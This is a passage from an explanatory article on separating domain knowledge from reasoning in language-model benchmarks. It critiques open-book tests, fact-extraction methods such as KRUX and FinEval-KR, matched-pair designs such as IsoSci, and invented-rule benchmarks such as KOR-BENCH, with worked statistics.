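| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | +26.1 | GPQA +15.1, medical exam +2.6 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Fine-tuning on a thinking model's solutions | +22.1 | GPQA +13.3, medical exam −2.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | +3.1 | Code and knowledge-heavy tests −1.8 |
| *When Domains Interact* | Qwen3-4B-Base | Reinforcement learning | +25.7 | GPQA +9.0, logic +9.0 |
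| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | Not measured separately | SciReas +4.9 |

In the last of these, the model scored 37.1% on SciReas before training, 40.5% after training on science solutions, and 42.0% after training on mathematics solutions. This appears to be strong evidence for general reasoning, since training on mathematics raised the science score more than training on science did.

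The breakdown of SciReas-Pro suggests that mathematics training mostly helped with the mathematics inside science problems. On the 88 items with no numbers in the question, the untrained model got 11 right, the mathematics-trained model 12, the science-trained model 21, and a model trained on both 25. These numbers are small, but a Llama model showed no gain from mathematics training on the same items. The science-trained model may have learned facts as well as methods from the science solutions, so its improvement isn't clearly a gain in reasoning.

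### Why the training studies disagree

The studies began with models at different stages of training. Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base had little or no training in how to answer questions, while Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long solutions. Training on a few thousand problems can bring out a lot of unused ability in the first kind of model. The second kind has less unused ability, which may be why even the mathematics score of Hu and colleagues' model rose by only 3.1 points.

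An untrained model may also fail because it doesn't give its answer in the form the test accepts. In *When Domains Interact*, GPQA scores started at about 10%, although random guessing among four options would give 25%. Mathematics training raised the score to 19.6%, which is still below guessing, and that gain could come entirely from learning to give answers in the accepted form. Science training raised the score to 36.9%, which guessing can't explain.

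Bad formatting can also hide a real gain. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the starting model Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. A score that low can't measure medical reasoning or knowledge, and it weakens the claim that nothing carried over to medicine. Testers should count how many answers the marking program failed to read before they interpret a change in score.

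The choice of test fields matters too. Much of the evidence for wide transfer comes from GPQA, code and planning, which have much in common with mathematics. The medical exam is the furthest from mathematics of Huan and colleagues' reasoning tests, and reinforcement learning raised scores on it by 2.6 points. That is fairly close to the gain of roughly zero that Hu and colleagues found across law, finance and medicine. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reuses Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems with a second family of models, also argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled.

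Transfer also depends on which field the model is trained on. In *When Domains Interact*, training on logic problems raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics took the logic score to only 30%, compared with 98% after training on logic. The paper suggests that pretraining had already included plenty of mathematics, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out that knowledge. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) likewise trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone, which raised its ceiling on hard mathematics problems from 16% to 36%.

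Other work disagrees about which fields benefit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies mathematics as the best field to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other fields. Its figures are guaranteed minimum scores, and measured scores can show a different pattern. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that which other fields improve depends heavily on the training field. An experiment that trains only on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning is general.

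Another drawback of training as a test is that it doesn't really keep a model's knowledge fixed. *When Domains Interact* trained a model on science and then on mathematics, and its GPQA score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, presumably because the later training disrupted what the model had learned. A drop in law or medicine after mathematics training may therefore come from forgetting, so it doesn't show that those fields need no reasoning. The first version of the test avoids this problem because the model stays the same.

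### Better reasoning or better recall?

The main objection to both versions is that more thinking can also help a model recall facts. In the house-sale problem, a model might remember the tax exclusion only after writing a few sentences about selling a home, though its counting and subtraction could have been correct all along.

An item can require reasoning even when adding reasoning produces no gain, and this is just as easy to miss. If the model never learned about the exclusion, no amount of thinking will produce it, but anyone who knows the rule still has to reason to answer the item.

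The earlier formula shows how these cases mix. It gives the score as the share of facts recalled (k) times the chance of reasoning correctly with them (r). The numbers are invented.

| What thinking does | k, fast → slow | r, fast → slow | Score, fast → slow | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves reasoning where the model knows most facts | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.40 → 0.72 | 32 points |
| Improves reasoning where it lacks most facts | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 8 points |
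| Improves only recall | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.45 → 0.72 | 27 points |
| Changes nothing, because the reasoning is easy | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0 points |

Reasoning improves by the same amount in the first two rows, but the score rises four times as much where the model knows more. In the third row, the score rises 27 points even though reasoning doesn't improve. A tester who sees only the scores might call the first and third fields reasoning-heavy and the second knowledge-heavy.

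The MMLU results fit more than one of these rows. Qwen's flat score in professional law could mean that the items need little reasoning, that the model didn't know the relevant American law, or that thinking corrected as many answers as it spoiled. The large gains in college mathematics are easier to interpret, because models know most of the formulas and mainly have to apply them. Some of the gain may still come from remembering the right theorem.

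A tester can narrow down why thinking raises the law score by putting the relevant rule above each question and rerunning the test with and without thinking. If thinking still raises the score, better recall of that rule can't be the cause.

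## Supplying the facts and scoring what remains

In an open-book test, the tester runs every item twice, once as written and once with the facts it requires in the prompt. If a model fails only the first time, it probably lacked a fact or couldn't recall it. If it fails both times, missing knowledge is a less likely explanation.

The tester starts by listing the facts for each item. The house-sale item needs one main rule, the $250,000 exclusion with its ownership and residence conditions. The list should leave out anything specific to this seller, because telling the model that 27 months of residence is enough would do part of its reasoning. The safest approach is to copy the rule from the statute or ask someone who hasn't seen the answer to write it.

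The closed-book prompt should contain unrelated facts of about the same length, so that the extra text can't explain a difference. The tester then counts the items in each of four groups. In this invented example, a model answers 100 tax items.

| | Right with the facts | Wrong with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the facts | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong without the facts | 31 | 27 |

Supplying the facts raises the score from 42% to 71%, a gain of 29 points with a standard error of about 5, so missing knowledge explains roughly half of the 58 original errors. The remaining 29 errors include misread questions and wrong answer keys as well as reasoning failures.

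Printing a single rule also tells the model which rule to use, something an accountant has to work out. The tester can add a third run that lists the rule among others, such as those for rented or inherited houses. If the score is much lower than with the single rule, the model has trouble choosing the right rule even when it is supplied.

### What counts as a fact?

In a small finance experiment, Dou, Shen and colleagues (*FinEval-KR*, 2025) gave models two levels of help on 200 problems they had written, each requiring one formula. They added irrelevant information to the prompts that gave less help. Qwen2.5-7B solved 58.0% of the problems unaided, 72.4% when the prompt listed the variables and their values, and 85.9% when it also gave the formula. GPT-4o solved 64.5%, 80.5% and 92.5%.

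Of the information supplied, only the formula was domain knowledge. It added 13.5 points for Qwen and 12 for GPT-4o, slightly less than half of each model's total gain. Dou and colleagues attribute the whole gain to knowledge, but the values were already in the question, so listing them only saved the model the work of picking them out.

The list of values can even decide a debatable point. In the sample problem, an investor buys a fund for 50,000 yuan at the beginning of 2022, and the question asks for the annual growth rate if it is worth 67,000 yuan on 7 April 2025. The list gives the period as 3 years, so the expected answer is about 10.2%. A model that counted the extra three months would get about 9.4% and be marked wrong, although its answer is arguably better.

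### KRUX: facts from another model's reasoning

Writing fact lists by hand for thousands of items is slow, so Li and colleagues automated the job. Their method, KRUX (Knowledge & Reasoning Utilization Exams), uses science items from the SciReas suite and has three steps:

1. A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 reads the reasoning and rewrites each fact in it as a general sentence that makes sense without the question.
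3. The tested model gets these sentences above the question and answers it.

They repeated the last step five times with the facts in different random orders and averaged the scores. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and versions of each trained to reason through problems in mathematics, science or both.

They inspected the facts from 300 samples of reasoning and reported that none revealed the final answer. They also gave each original model the facts from its own reasoning. On GPQA, Qwen's score went from 35.3% to 34.2% and Llama's from 28.1% to 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1 therefore probably did not add its own knowledge when it extracted the facts.

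However, giving a model its own facts can't show whether they leak an answer. If Qwen's facts point to the answer Qwen already chose, its score will stay the same. A similar leak in facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would raise Qwen's score, because DeepSeek-R1 is right more often.

The table shows percentages of correct answers on GPQA and LabBench, a set of laboratory biology tasks.

| Setup | Qwen, GPQA | Qwen, LabBench | Llama, GPQA | Llama, LabBench |
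|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 33.6 |
| Original model with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 47.2 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| Best reasoning-trained version without those facts | 41.6 | 35.6 | 39.4 | 36.6 |
| Version trained on mathematics and science, with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 54.5 | 43.9 | 54.7 | 48.7 |

When given facts from DeepSeek-R1, the original models beat the best reasoning-trained versions by at least 10% in relative terms, or 4 to 6 points. Li and colleagues describe this result as an upper bound because the facts come from a much stronger model working on the same question.

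Reasoning-trained models also gained from the facts. On GPQA, Qwen trained on both subjects improved by 13.7 points, and Llama by 15.3. If training had mainly improved recall, giving the trained and original models the same facts should have closed most of the gap between them. On GPQA, trained Qwen led the original by 6.6 points when each model had the facts from its own reasoning and by 7.3 when both had DeepSeek-R1's. On MMLU-Pro, its lead shrank from 6.7 points to 2.8. Better recall may therefore explain much of the benefit of training on MMLU-Pro, but little of it on GPQA.

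Third, the original Qwen scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given facts from the reasoning of a version trained only on mathematics, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning. To test whether the training had added these facts, Li and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions. The original Qwen answered 82.5% of the questions about the MMLU-Pro facts correctly, and the trained version 81.5%. On the GPQA facts, they scored 72.3% and 73.0%.

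They conclude that the training made Qwen better at recalling relevant facts it already had. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* supports this explanation, estimating that thinking recovers 40–65% of facts that a model has stored but only 5–15% of those it hasn't.

The original Qwen didn't know all the supplied facts, though, and recognising a fact among several options is easier than recalling it. The trained version also incorrectly answered 27% of the questions about its own GPQA statements, so some of those statements or questions may be faulty. Errors in the statements would matter because *Thinking to Recall* found that a false fact partway through a model's reasoning makes a false final answer more likely. Anyone who extracts facts this way should check them against a textbook.

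### Do the facts also contain a plan?

A list of facts chosen for one question can show how to solve it. For a problem about converting cups to gallons, DeepSeek-R1 extracted three facts: a gallon is 16 cups, doubling means multiplying by two, and converting to a larger unit means dividing. These facts give the complete method, so the solver only has to put in the problem's numbers.

Some lists include facts that point to the answer. One GPQA question describes a gene therapy and asks which of four structures it doesn't involve: lariats, antisense molecules, R-loops or polyA tails. The facts from Qwen's reasoning include that this process "does not involve R-loops", so a model could pick that option without knowing any biology. DeepSeek-R1's list covers all four options and rules out a direct role for R-loops and polyA tails. These examples are hard to reconcile with the finding that none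 of the inspected facts gave away an answer.

Li and colleagues tested whether the facts contained hidden plans by mixing the facts for each MMLU-Pro question with those for five other questions in the same subject, in random order. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. Averaged over the two original models and six trained versions, the gain fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. Li and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence that the facts provide general knowledge, not a solution to one question.

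The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because the question's own facts are still in the prompt. A plan or leaked answer would be harder to find among the other facts, but it would still be there. The smaller gain could mean that the model missed the plan or that the extra text distracted it.

A more direct check is to show a model the facts and the answer options without the question. If it scores clearly higher than with the options alone, the facts probably contain clues to the answer. The tester could also replace the tailored list of facts with a textbook chapter or a full set of rules.

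*ListQA* (2026) does this with general source material, asking for factual answers in list form and then repeating the questions with the source page in the prompt. Adding the page improved every model's score by far more than thinking did. It also changed the ranking, moving Google's Gemma 4 31B from below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to above both. Smaller models still had trouble organising the facts in the prompt.

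### FinEval-KR: finding the cause of each error

The main test in *FinEval-KR* supplies facts only after a model answers incorrectly. OpenAI's o1 wrote the test's 9,782 Chinese finance questions from nine textbooks. A second model judges each answer and, if it is wrong, identifies the first faulty step and lists the apparently missing knowledge. The tested model then tries again with that knowledge in the prompt.

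If the second answer is right, or goes wrong at a later step, the judge puts the original error down to knowledge. If the same step fails again, it counts as a reasoning error. Dou and colleagues then calculate two scores:

Knowledge score = 1 − F ÷ T

Reasoning score = C ÷ (N − E)

F is the number of different facts involved in knowledge errors, and T is the number of different facts in the whole test. C is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and E the number of knowledge errors.

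Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and makes 25 knowledge errors and 15 reasoning errors. Its reasoning score is 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. If the test covers 200 facts and the knowledge errors involve 30 of them, its knowledge score is 85%.

The table shows results for five of the 18 models, all now old. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the reasoning score, and isn't in the paper.

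| Model | Accuracy (%) | Knowledge score (%) | Reasoning score (%) | Share of errors due to knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 96.3 | 92.3 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 95.2 | 90.6 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 48 |
| Fin-R1-7B, a finance model | 41.5 | 75.1 | 55.7 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.3 | 75.3 | 39.7 | 40 |

Because the top models have similar knowledge scores, Dou and colleagues conclude that knowledge is no longer their main limitation. But by their own method, missing knowledge caused about half of GPT-4.1's errors. Stronger models make fewer errors of both kinds, so missing knowledge can still account for a large share of the errors that remain.

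They also score the models separately on five levels of thinking and report that applying knowledge is the weakest skill. Those scores are unreliable, because several of DeepSeek-R1's level scores are higher than its reasoning score, even though the formula multiplies the reasoning score by a penalty that can only lower it.

A more basic problem with the rule for assigning causes is that a reminder can fix a mistake even when the model already knew the fact. In one example, a model works out monthly loan payments using the annual interest rate of 6% instead of the monthly rate of 0.5%. The judge lists the need for a monthly rate as the missing fact, but the model might have known that and made a slip. Some second attempts would also succeed by luck. The tester could estimate how many by having the model try again with unrelated facts.

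Finance experts reviewed the judge's decisions and agreed with 93% of the causes it gave. Errors in the answer key may be a bigger concern. A sample check found the dataset more than 90% accurate, so several percent of the questions could be faulty. The best models got only about 13% wrong, and faulty questions could account for much of that. These wrong answers would usually count as reasoning errors, since no extra fact can make a model match a wrong key.

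### Scoring the facts and steps in written reasoning

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* scores a model's written reasoning without giving it any facts. GPT-4o divides the reasoning into steps and picks out the medical fact in each one. It then retrieves a passage from medical textbooks and judges whether the fact agrees with it. The knowledge index is the share of steps that pass:

Knowledge index = steps with a correct fact ÷ t

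Here t is the number of steps. The information gain measures how much the steps help to reach the right answer. After each step, a separate model calculates how likely the correct answer is, and the researchers convert this probability into perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. For a one-word answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability. The information gain is the average drop in perplexity per step:

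Information gain = [(P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + … + (Pₜ₋₁ − Pₜ)] ÷ t = (P₀ − Pₜ) ÷ t

P₀ is the perplexity before the first step, and Pₜ is the perplexity after the last one. If the probability of the right answer rises from 25% to 80%, perplexity falls from 4 to 1.25. The information gain is then 0.55 if the reasoning takes five steps, but about 0.28 if it takes ten.

The intermediate perplexities cancel out, so the score depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps, and can't show whether any one step was sound. It also penalises longer explanations. The researchers report that supervised fine-tuning cut information gain by 38.9% on average, which they describe as worse reasoning. But the models also wrote more steps after fine-tuning, which would lower the score even if they ended up assigning the answer the same probability.

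The paper's best-known result concerns distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's solutions. The researchers gave the same medical training to ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and to a Qwen model that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using mostly mathematics and code. They averaged each model's scores over five medical benchmarks.

| Starting model | Medical training | Accuracy (%) | Knowledge index (%) | Information gain |
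|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | Fine-tuning | 38.1 | 56.5 | 2.25 |
| Distilled Qwen | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 54.3 | 2.31 |
| Ordinary Qwen | Fine-tuning | 52.8 | 63.4 | 2.35 |
| Ordinary Qwen | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 64.2 | 2.35 |

The distilled model's skill in mathematics didn't carry over to medicine. Its information gain was close to the ordinary model's, but its knowledge index was 7 to 10 points lower, so weaker medical knowledge seems the more likely cause. The averages for information gain are hard to interpret, though, because the values are around 9 on MedMCQA and below 2 on all the other benchmarks.

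DeepSeek's model card also lists the distilled model's base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics. The gap may therefore come partly from that specialisation, not only from learning DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning.

In four of the five medical benchmarks, accuracy correlated more strongly with the knowledge index than with information gain. For PubMedQA, the correlations were 0.90 with the knowledge index and 0.47 with information gain. These correlations come from only a few training variants of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so they are weak evidence about medicine in general. For mathematics, the researchers had no suitable reference database, so they could calculate only information gain.

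The knowledge index measures the facts a model writes, which may differ from the facts it has learned. Reinforcement learning alone raised the index from 49.7% to 60.2%, though it teaches a model few new facts. The paper attributes the gain to the model learning to avoid lines of reasoning that contain false statements. Correct facts don't guarantee a correct answer. In one case, every fact in the distilled model's reasoning was right, but the model recommended an eye treatment without considering a safer one.

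### Reciting the law and applying it

Law has an official text, so a tester can measure knowledge of it precisely. *CLaw* divides all 306 Chinese national statutes, including their earlier versions, into 64,849 entries. In one task, a model reads a provision and must give its article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. The best of ten models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, got the article number right 58.8% of the time. Average accuracy at the paragraph level was about a third of that at the article level.

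Models also recall exact references poorly outside Chinese law. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) found that they struggle to recall citations of US cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models did worst, among the simpler tasks, at naming the judge who decided a case and confirming that a rule exists.

*CLaw* also tests reasoning on 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court published as guidance for other courts. A language model marks each answer out of 100 against the court's own reasoning. Across the ten models, these marks correlated at 0.61 with recall of article numbers and 0.70 with recall of paragraph numbers. With so few models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.9.

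Doubao led in recall but came seventh on the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 84.8, although it was weaker at recall than the leading Chinese models. A model, like a lawyer, may understand a rule without remembering its number, so the recall test probably understates how much usable law the models know.

A model can also know a rule and fail to apply it. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law still governs many disputes about earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether given provisions came from the Code or from an older statute, and the models were right 88–100% of the time. All nine also scored above 80% on questions about when each version applies. But when asked to choose the provisions for real cases under the older law, none scored above 25% at its main reasoning setting.

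Simple hints about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on these cases from about 13–15% to 47–50%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, from about 2% to 10–13%. The models had already shown that they knew most of the rules, but a tester using only an open-book test would attribute these gains to missing knowledge. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should quiz the model separately on the supplied facts, as Huang and colleagues did.

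### Tax rules that models haven't memorised

Supplying facts makes little difference if a model already knows them. *TaxReasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the case for most existing benchmarks in finance and science, because they rely on formulas that rarely change and that models saw in training. It cites a finding that missing knowledge caused fewer than 10% of errors on the science benchmark SciBench, and notes that DeepSeek-R1 scores over 90% on most financial reasoning benchmarks.

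Their own benchmark has 940 questions based on 90 recent Chinese tax documents. Each question requires 2.8 clauses on average. They tested 13 models without documents and then with those experts had marked as relevant. For the human scores, two accountants in each condition answered 50 of the questions.

| | Without documents (%) | With the relevant documents (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
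| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 62.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 64.1 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.4 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 19.6 | 51.3 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 14.8 | 2.0 |
| Accountants | 61 | 82 | 21 |

GPT-4o gained very little from being given the tax rules because it couldn't make much use of them, so the small gain doesn't show that it already knew them. Under the k × r formula, dividing the score without the rules by the score with them should give the share of facts that a model knows. The result is 86% for GPT-4o and 49% for Gemini, which is hard to believe. The formula probably fails here because GPT-4o could solve only the easiest questions, and those may depend on well-known rules. The gain from supplying facts is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows if the model reasons badly.

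The errors that remain aren't all failures of reasoning either. The models got whole documents and had to find the right clauses in them. When a search tool supplied five documents instead, Claude Opus 4 scored only 44.9%, so a test that uses search also measures how well the search works. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), models had all the taxpayer information they needed to complete US tax returns but still misused tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility.

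The answer key needs checking here as well. In the paper's main example, a business owner is entitled to a 10,000-yuan disability reduction, but the published solution uses 6,000 yuan in one step and 10,000 in another, giving a total reduction of 324,750 yuan. Using 10,000 throughout gives about 323,083, which is outside the benchmark's 0.2% tolerance. If the test questions contain similar mistakes, giving a model the right documents won't help it score on those questions.

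### The share changes with the model and the date

The share of a benchmark's errors due to missing knowledge depends on the model being tested. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attributed 35% of the GPT-4o errors they examined on MMLU-Pro to missing expertise. *LiveMedBench* (2026) examined the 100 worst answers from each of six models on recent medical cases. Knowledge gaps caused only 0–8% of the leading models' failures, while 35–48% came from neglecting the patient's circumstances or failing to combine them. These studies used different questions and methods, so they can't show how fast the share is falling. But an estimate based on GPT-4o shouldn't be applied to a newer model without another test.

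The share can also rise. Suppose Congress raised the home-sale exclusion for single sellers to $300,000. Models that had learned only the old limit would start to fail questions about new sales, though their reasoning would be as good as before. Printing the new rule would help them a great deal but do little for a model that had already learned it. Reports of open-book results should therefore state the model, the test date and the version of the rules that the items use.

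## Problems with matched structure or invented rules

Putting the facts in the prompt controls for knowledge in existing items. Benchmark writers who create new items have two other options. They can write pairs of problems that have the same solution steps but use facts from different fields, so that a gap between the two scores should come from the facts. Or they can invent the rules and state them in full in the problem, so that no model can have learned them beforehand.

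### The same steps in two sciences

For IsoSci, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, built 144 pairs of problems in physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Two problems form a matched pair if they meet four conditions:

1. They come from different fields.
2. They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and putting in numbers, or converting units.
3. Every fact in one solution has a counterpart in the other, and swapping the facts turns one solution into the other.
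4. The two solutions have no facts in common.

In one pair, the physics problem gives 2 moles of an ideal gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres and asks for the pressure. The solver recalls the gas law, PV = nRT, puts in the numbers and gets about 1 atmosphere. The chemistry problem gives the concentration of a weak acid (C = 0.10) and its dissociation constant (Kₐ = 0.000018) and asks for the pH. The formula is pH = −log √(KₐC), and the answer is about 2.87. Both solutions consist of recalling a formula, substituting values and computing, so a model that solves the gas problem but not the acid problem probably doesn't know the acid formula.

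The model might also have made an arithmetic error, because the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division.

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study reasoning mode, a setting or training that makes a model write a long chain of thought before it answers. They made five comparisons between a reasoning configuration and a standard one. Two of these switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and the other three compared different models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. An item counts as a gain if the reasoning configuration gets it right and the standard one gets it wrong. Their measure is:

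Knowledge dependence = pairs with a gain on only one problem ÷ pairs with any gain

Across the five comparisons, 69 pairs had a gain, and in 63 of them (91.3%) the model improved on only one of the two problems. Both problems in a pair have the same steps, so a model that had become better at the steps should improve on both. Abdaljalil and colleagues therefore conclude that most gains depend on knowledge, and that on short science problems reasoning mode mainly helps models retrieve facts.

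### How many shared gains would chance produce?

Suppose the gains had nothing to do with knowledge or reasoning and simply fell on items at random. If g of the 288 items gain, each item has a g ÷ 288 chance of being one of them. The expected number of pairs in which both problems gain is then:

144 × (g ÷ 288)² = g² ÷ 576

The table applies this to each comparison.

| Comparison | Items gained | Pairs gaining twice, expected by chance | Pairs gaining twice, observed |
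|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 21 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 22 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Total | 75 | 2.3 | 6 |

With 75 gained items and 2.3 shared gains, about 73 pairs would have some gain, about 97% of them on only one problem. Pure noise would therefore produce a higher percentage than the 91.3% actually observed, so that figure can't show that the gains came from knowledge.

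Better reasoning can also produce a high value. Suppose a model gets 60% of items right in standard mode, and in reasoning mode it checks its arithmetic and corrects a random half of its errors. Each item then has a 20% chance of gaining, so both problems gain in 4% of pairs and only one gains in 32%. The measure is 32 ÷ 36, or 89%, although the model recalls no more facts than before. In many pairs, it had already solved one problem, so only the other could improve. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They call the measure an upper bound because better reasoning may help only with the harder problem in a pair.

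The six shared gains are more than the 2.3 expected by chance. If gains fell at random, six or more would occur only about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that gains go together within pairs, which, if anything, points towards reasoning. But most of the excess comes from comparing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B. The other four comparisons produced two shared gains, against 1.4 expected by chance. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B also differ in size and training, so reasoning mode may not have caused their shared gains.

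### Was there a gain to explain?

Turning reasoning on hardly changed the overall scores. Qwen3-32B got 21 items right that it had missed without reasoning and missed 20 that it had got right, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. This is what one would expect if the setting only made the answers vary a little. The researchers ran each item only once in each configuration, and 103 of the 144 pairs are multiple choice with four options, so lucky guesses could account for some of the changes.

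The standard configuration also involved reasoning, because every prompt told the model to think step by step and show its work. In the 20 pairs of responses the researchers inspected, the final answers were about equally long with reasoning on and off. The comparison therefore tests what extra thinking adds to an answer that already contains written steps. This is a weaker contrast than in the MMLU experiment, which compared a single letter with a long solution.

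About 23% of the calls to the models, counted over IsoSci and three other benchmarks, also returned no valid answer, mostly because the model reached the output limit. On IsoSci, the problem was concentrated in Qwen3-32B, which gave no valid answer to 88 of the 288 items with reasoning on and 86 with it off. Some of its apparent gains could be items on which it reached the limit in only one mode. Excluding the invalid responses lowered the measure only from 95.3% to 94.4% over the three main comparisons, but this isn't much reassurance, since random gains would give a similar value with or without those items.

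The results for o3-mini look wrong for another reason. It scored 25 points below GPT-4o-mini on IsoSci, which Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute to less efficient retrieval of knowledge. But it got only 43.6% of the MMLU physics questions right, compared with 65.1% of the much harder physics questions in GPQA Diamond. A model that can solve graduate-level physics is unlikely to lack undergraduate formulas. A fault in how the researchers collected or read its answers seems more likely.

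### Pairs that don't match

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner for each starting problem, and three language models, including Claude, rated the results. Of 429 candidate pairs, 217 passed, and the researchers kept 144 to balance the fields. As a check, two experts with doctoral-level training rated 50 candidates. Among the pairs that the models had accepted and on which the experts fully agreed, the experts accepted about 94%.

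Even so, both sample pairs in the paper's appendix have flaws. In one pair, the first question asks for the probability that the average oxygen intake of a sample of people on a treadmill falls within a certain range, and the second asks the same about the concentration of a salt solution. Both require the central limit theorem, a result from statistics, but no physics or chemistry, so the pair fails the fourth condition.

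The printed answer to both problems is 0.6247. That is correct for the treadmill problem, but the correct answer to the salt solution problem is about 0.878. A model that learned to solve both would get credit for only one, and the measure would count its better reasoning as a gain in knowledge. The judges had to note whether each answer seemed correct, but the rule for accepting a pair did not use these notes.

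The other sample pair has one problem about water in a pipe and one about gas passing through a membrane. The pipe problem takes an extra step because it gives diameters, which the solver has to square to compare the areas, while the membrane problem gives the areas directly. Both also depend on the idea that a constant flow moves faster through a smaller opening.

Researchers who use matched pairs should have experts solve both problems independently, without seeing the answers. They can then compare the two solutions line by line. This method would be especially useful outside the sciences, but harder to apply there. A tax rule and a medical dosing rule could both involve a threshold, an exception and a subtraction, but the legal exception may need interpretation, while a dosing limit is just a number.

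### What a better baseline would need

A tester could estimate the noise by running the same model twice in the same mode and treating one run as the "reasoning" run. Any gains between the two runs are accidental, so if the measure is still around 95%, a value of 95% for reasoning mode means little. The tester could also calculate the measure for losses. Few people would argue that a model forgot a fact because it thought for longer, so if losses also fall on one problem at a time, the pattern isn't specific to knowledge.

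The chance calculation could be more exact. Both problems in a pair can show a gain only if the standard configuration failed both. The simple formula treats these failures as independent, but failures on problems of matched difficulty should often occur together. For the three main comparisons, the formula gives an expected 1.3 shared gains. If the standard configuration always failed both problems or neither, the expected number would be 2.7. The observed number was 2, so these comparisons show no clear excess over chance.

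A tester can avoid choosing between those assumptions by using the real answers and shuffling the pairs, so that each problem gets a new partner with the same structure and a similar failure rate. The tester then counts the shared gains over many shuffles. If the true pairs share clearly more gains than the shuffled ones, the common steps probably matter. Running every item perhaps ten times in each mode would also help.

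To prove that the one-sided gains come from knowledge, the tester would still need an open-book run, with the formula printed above each problem.

IsoSci also covers only problems that take three to five steps, and Abdaljalil and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds for longer ones. Reasoning mode can't help much on problems this short, since a model that knows the gas law, for example, only has to multiply and divide.

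### Rules that no textbook contains

Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-BENCH*, took the second approach. They wrote or adapted 125 rules and ten questions for each, and every prompt states the rule in full. They call this knowledge-orthogonal reasoning, meaning that the answer depends on the stated rule and hardly at all on what a model learned in training. In their formal definition, R is the rule and K is background knowledge other than common sense. An item qualifies if:

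P(answer | R and K) ≈ P(answer | R) ≫ P(answer | K)

Here P is how strongly the information supports the right answer. Background knowledge should make little difference when added to the rule, and should be nearly useless without it.

Testers can't measure the middle term because they can't remove a model's background knowledge. They can withhold the rule, though, as Ma and colleagues did in a separate experiment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the five task types.

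| Type | What the rule defines | o1-preview | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | New mathematical symbols | 88.8 | 86.0 | 12.8 |
| Logic | Altered logical symbols and concepts | 63.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Cipher | Modified ways to encrypt text | 82.8 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| Puzzle | Grid, number and word games | 36.8 | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| Counterfactual | The facts of a fictional world | 92.8 | 92.0 | 9.2 |
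| All | | 72.9 | 58.0 | 12.6 |

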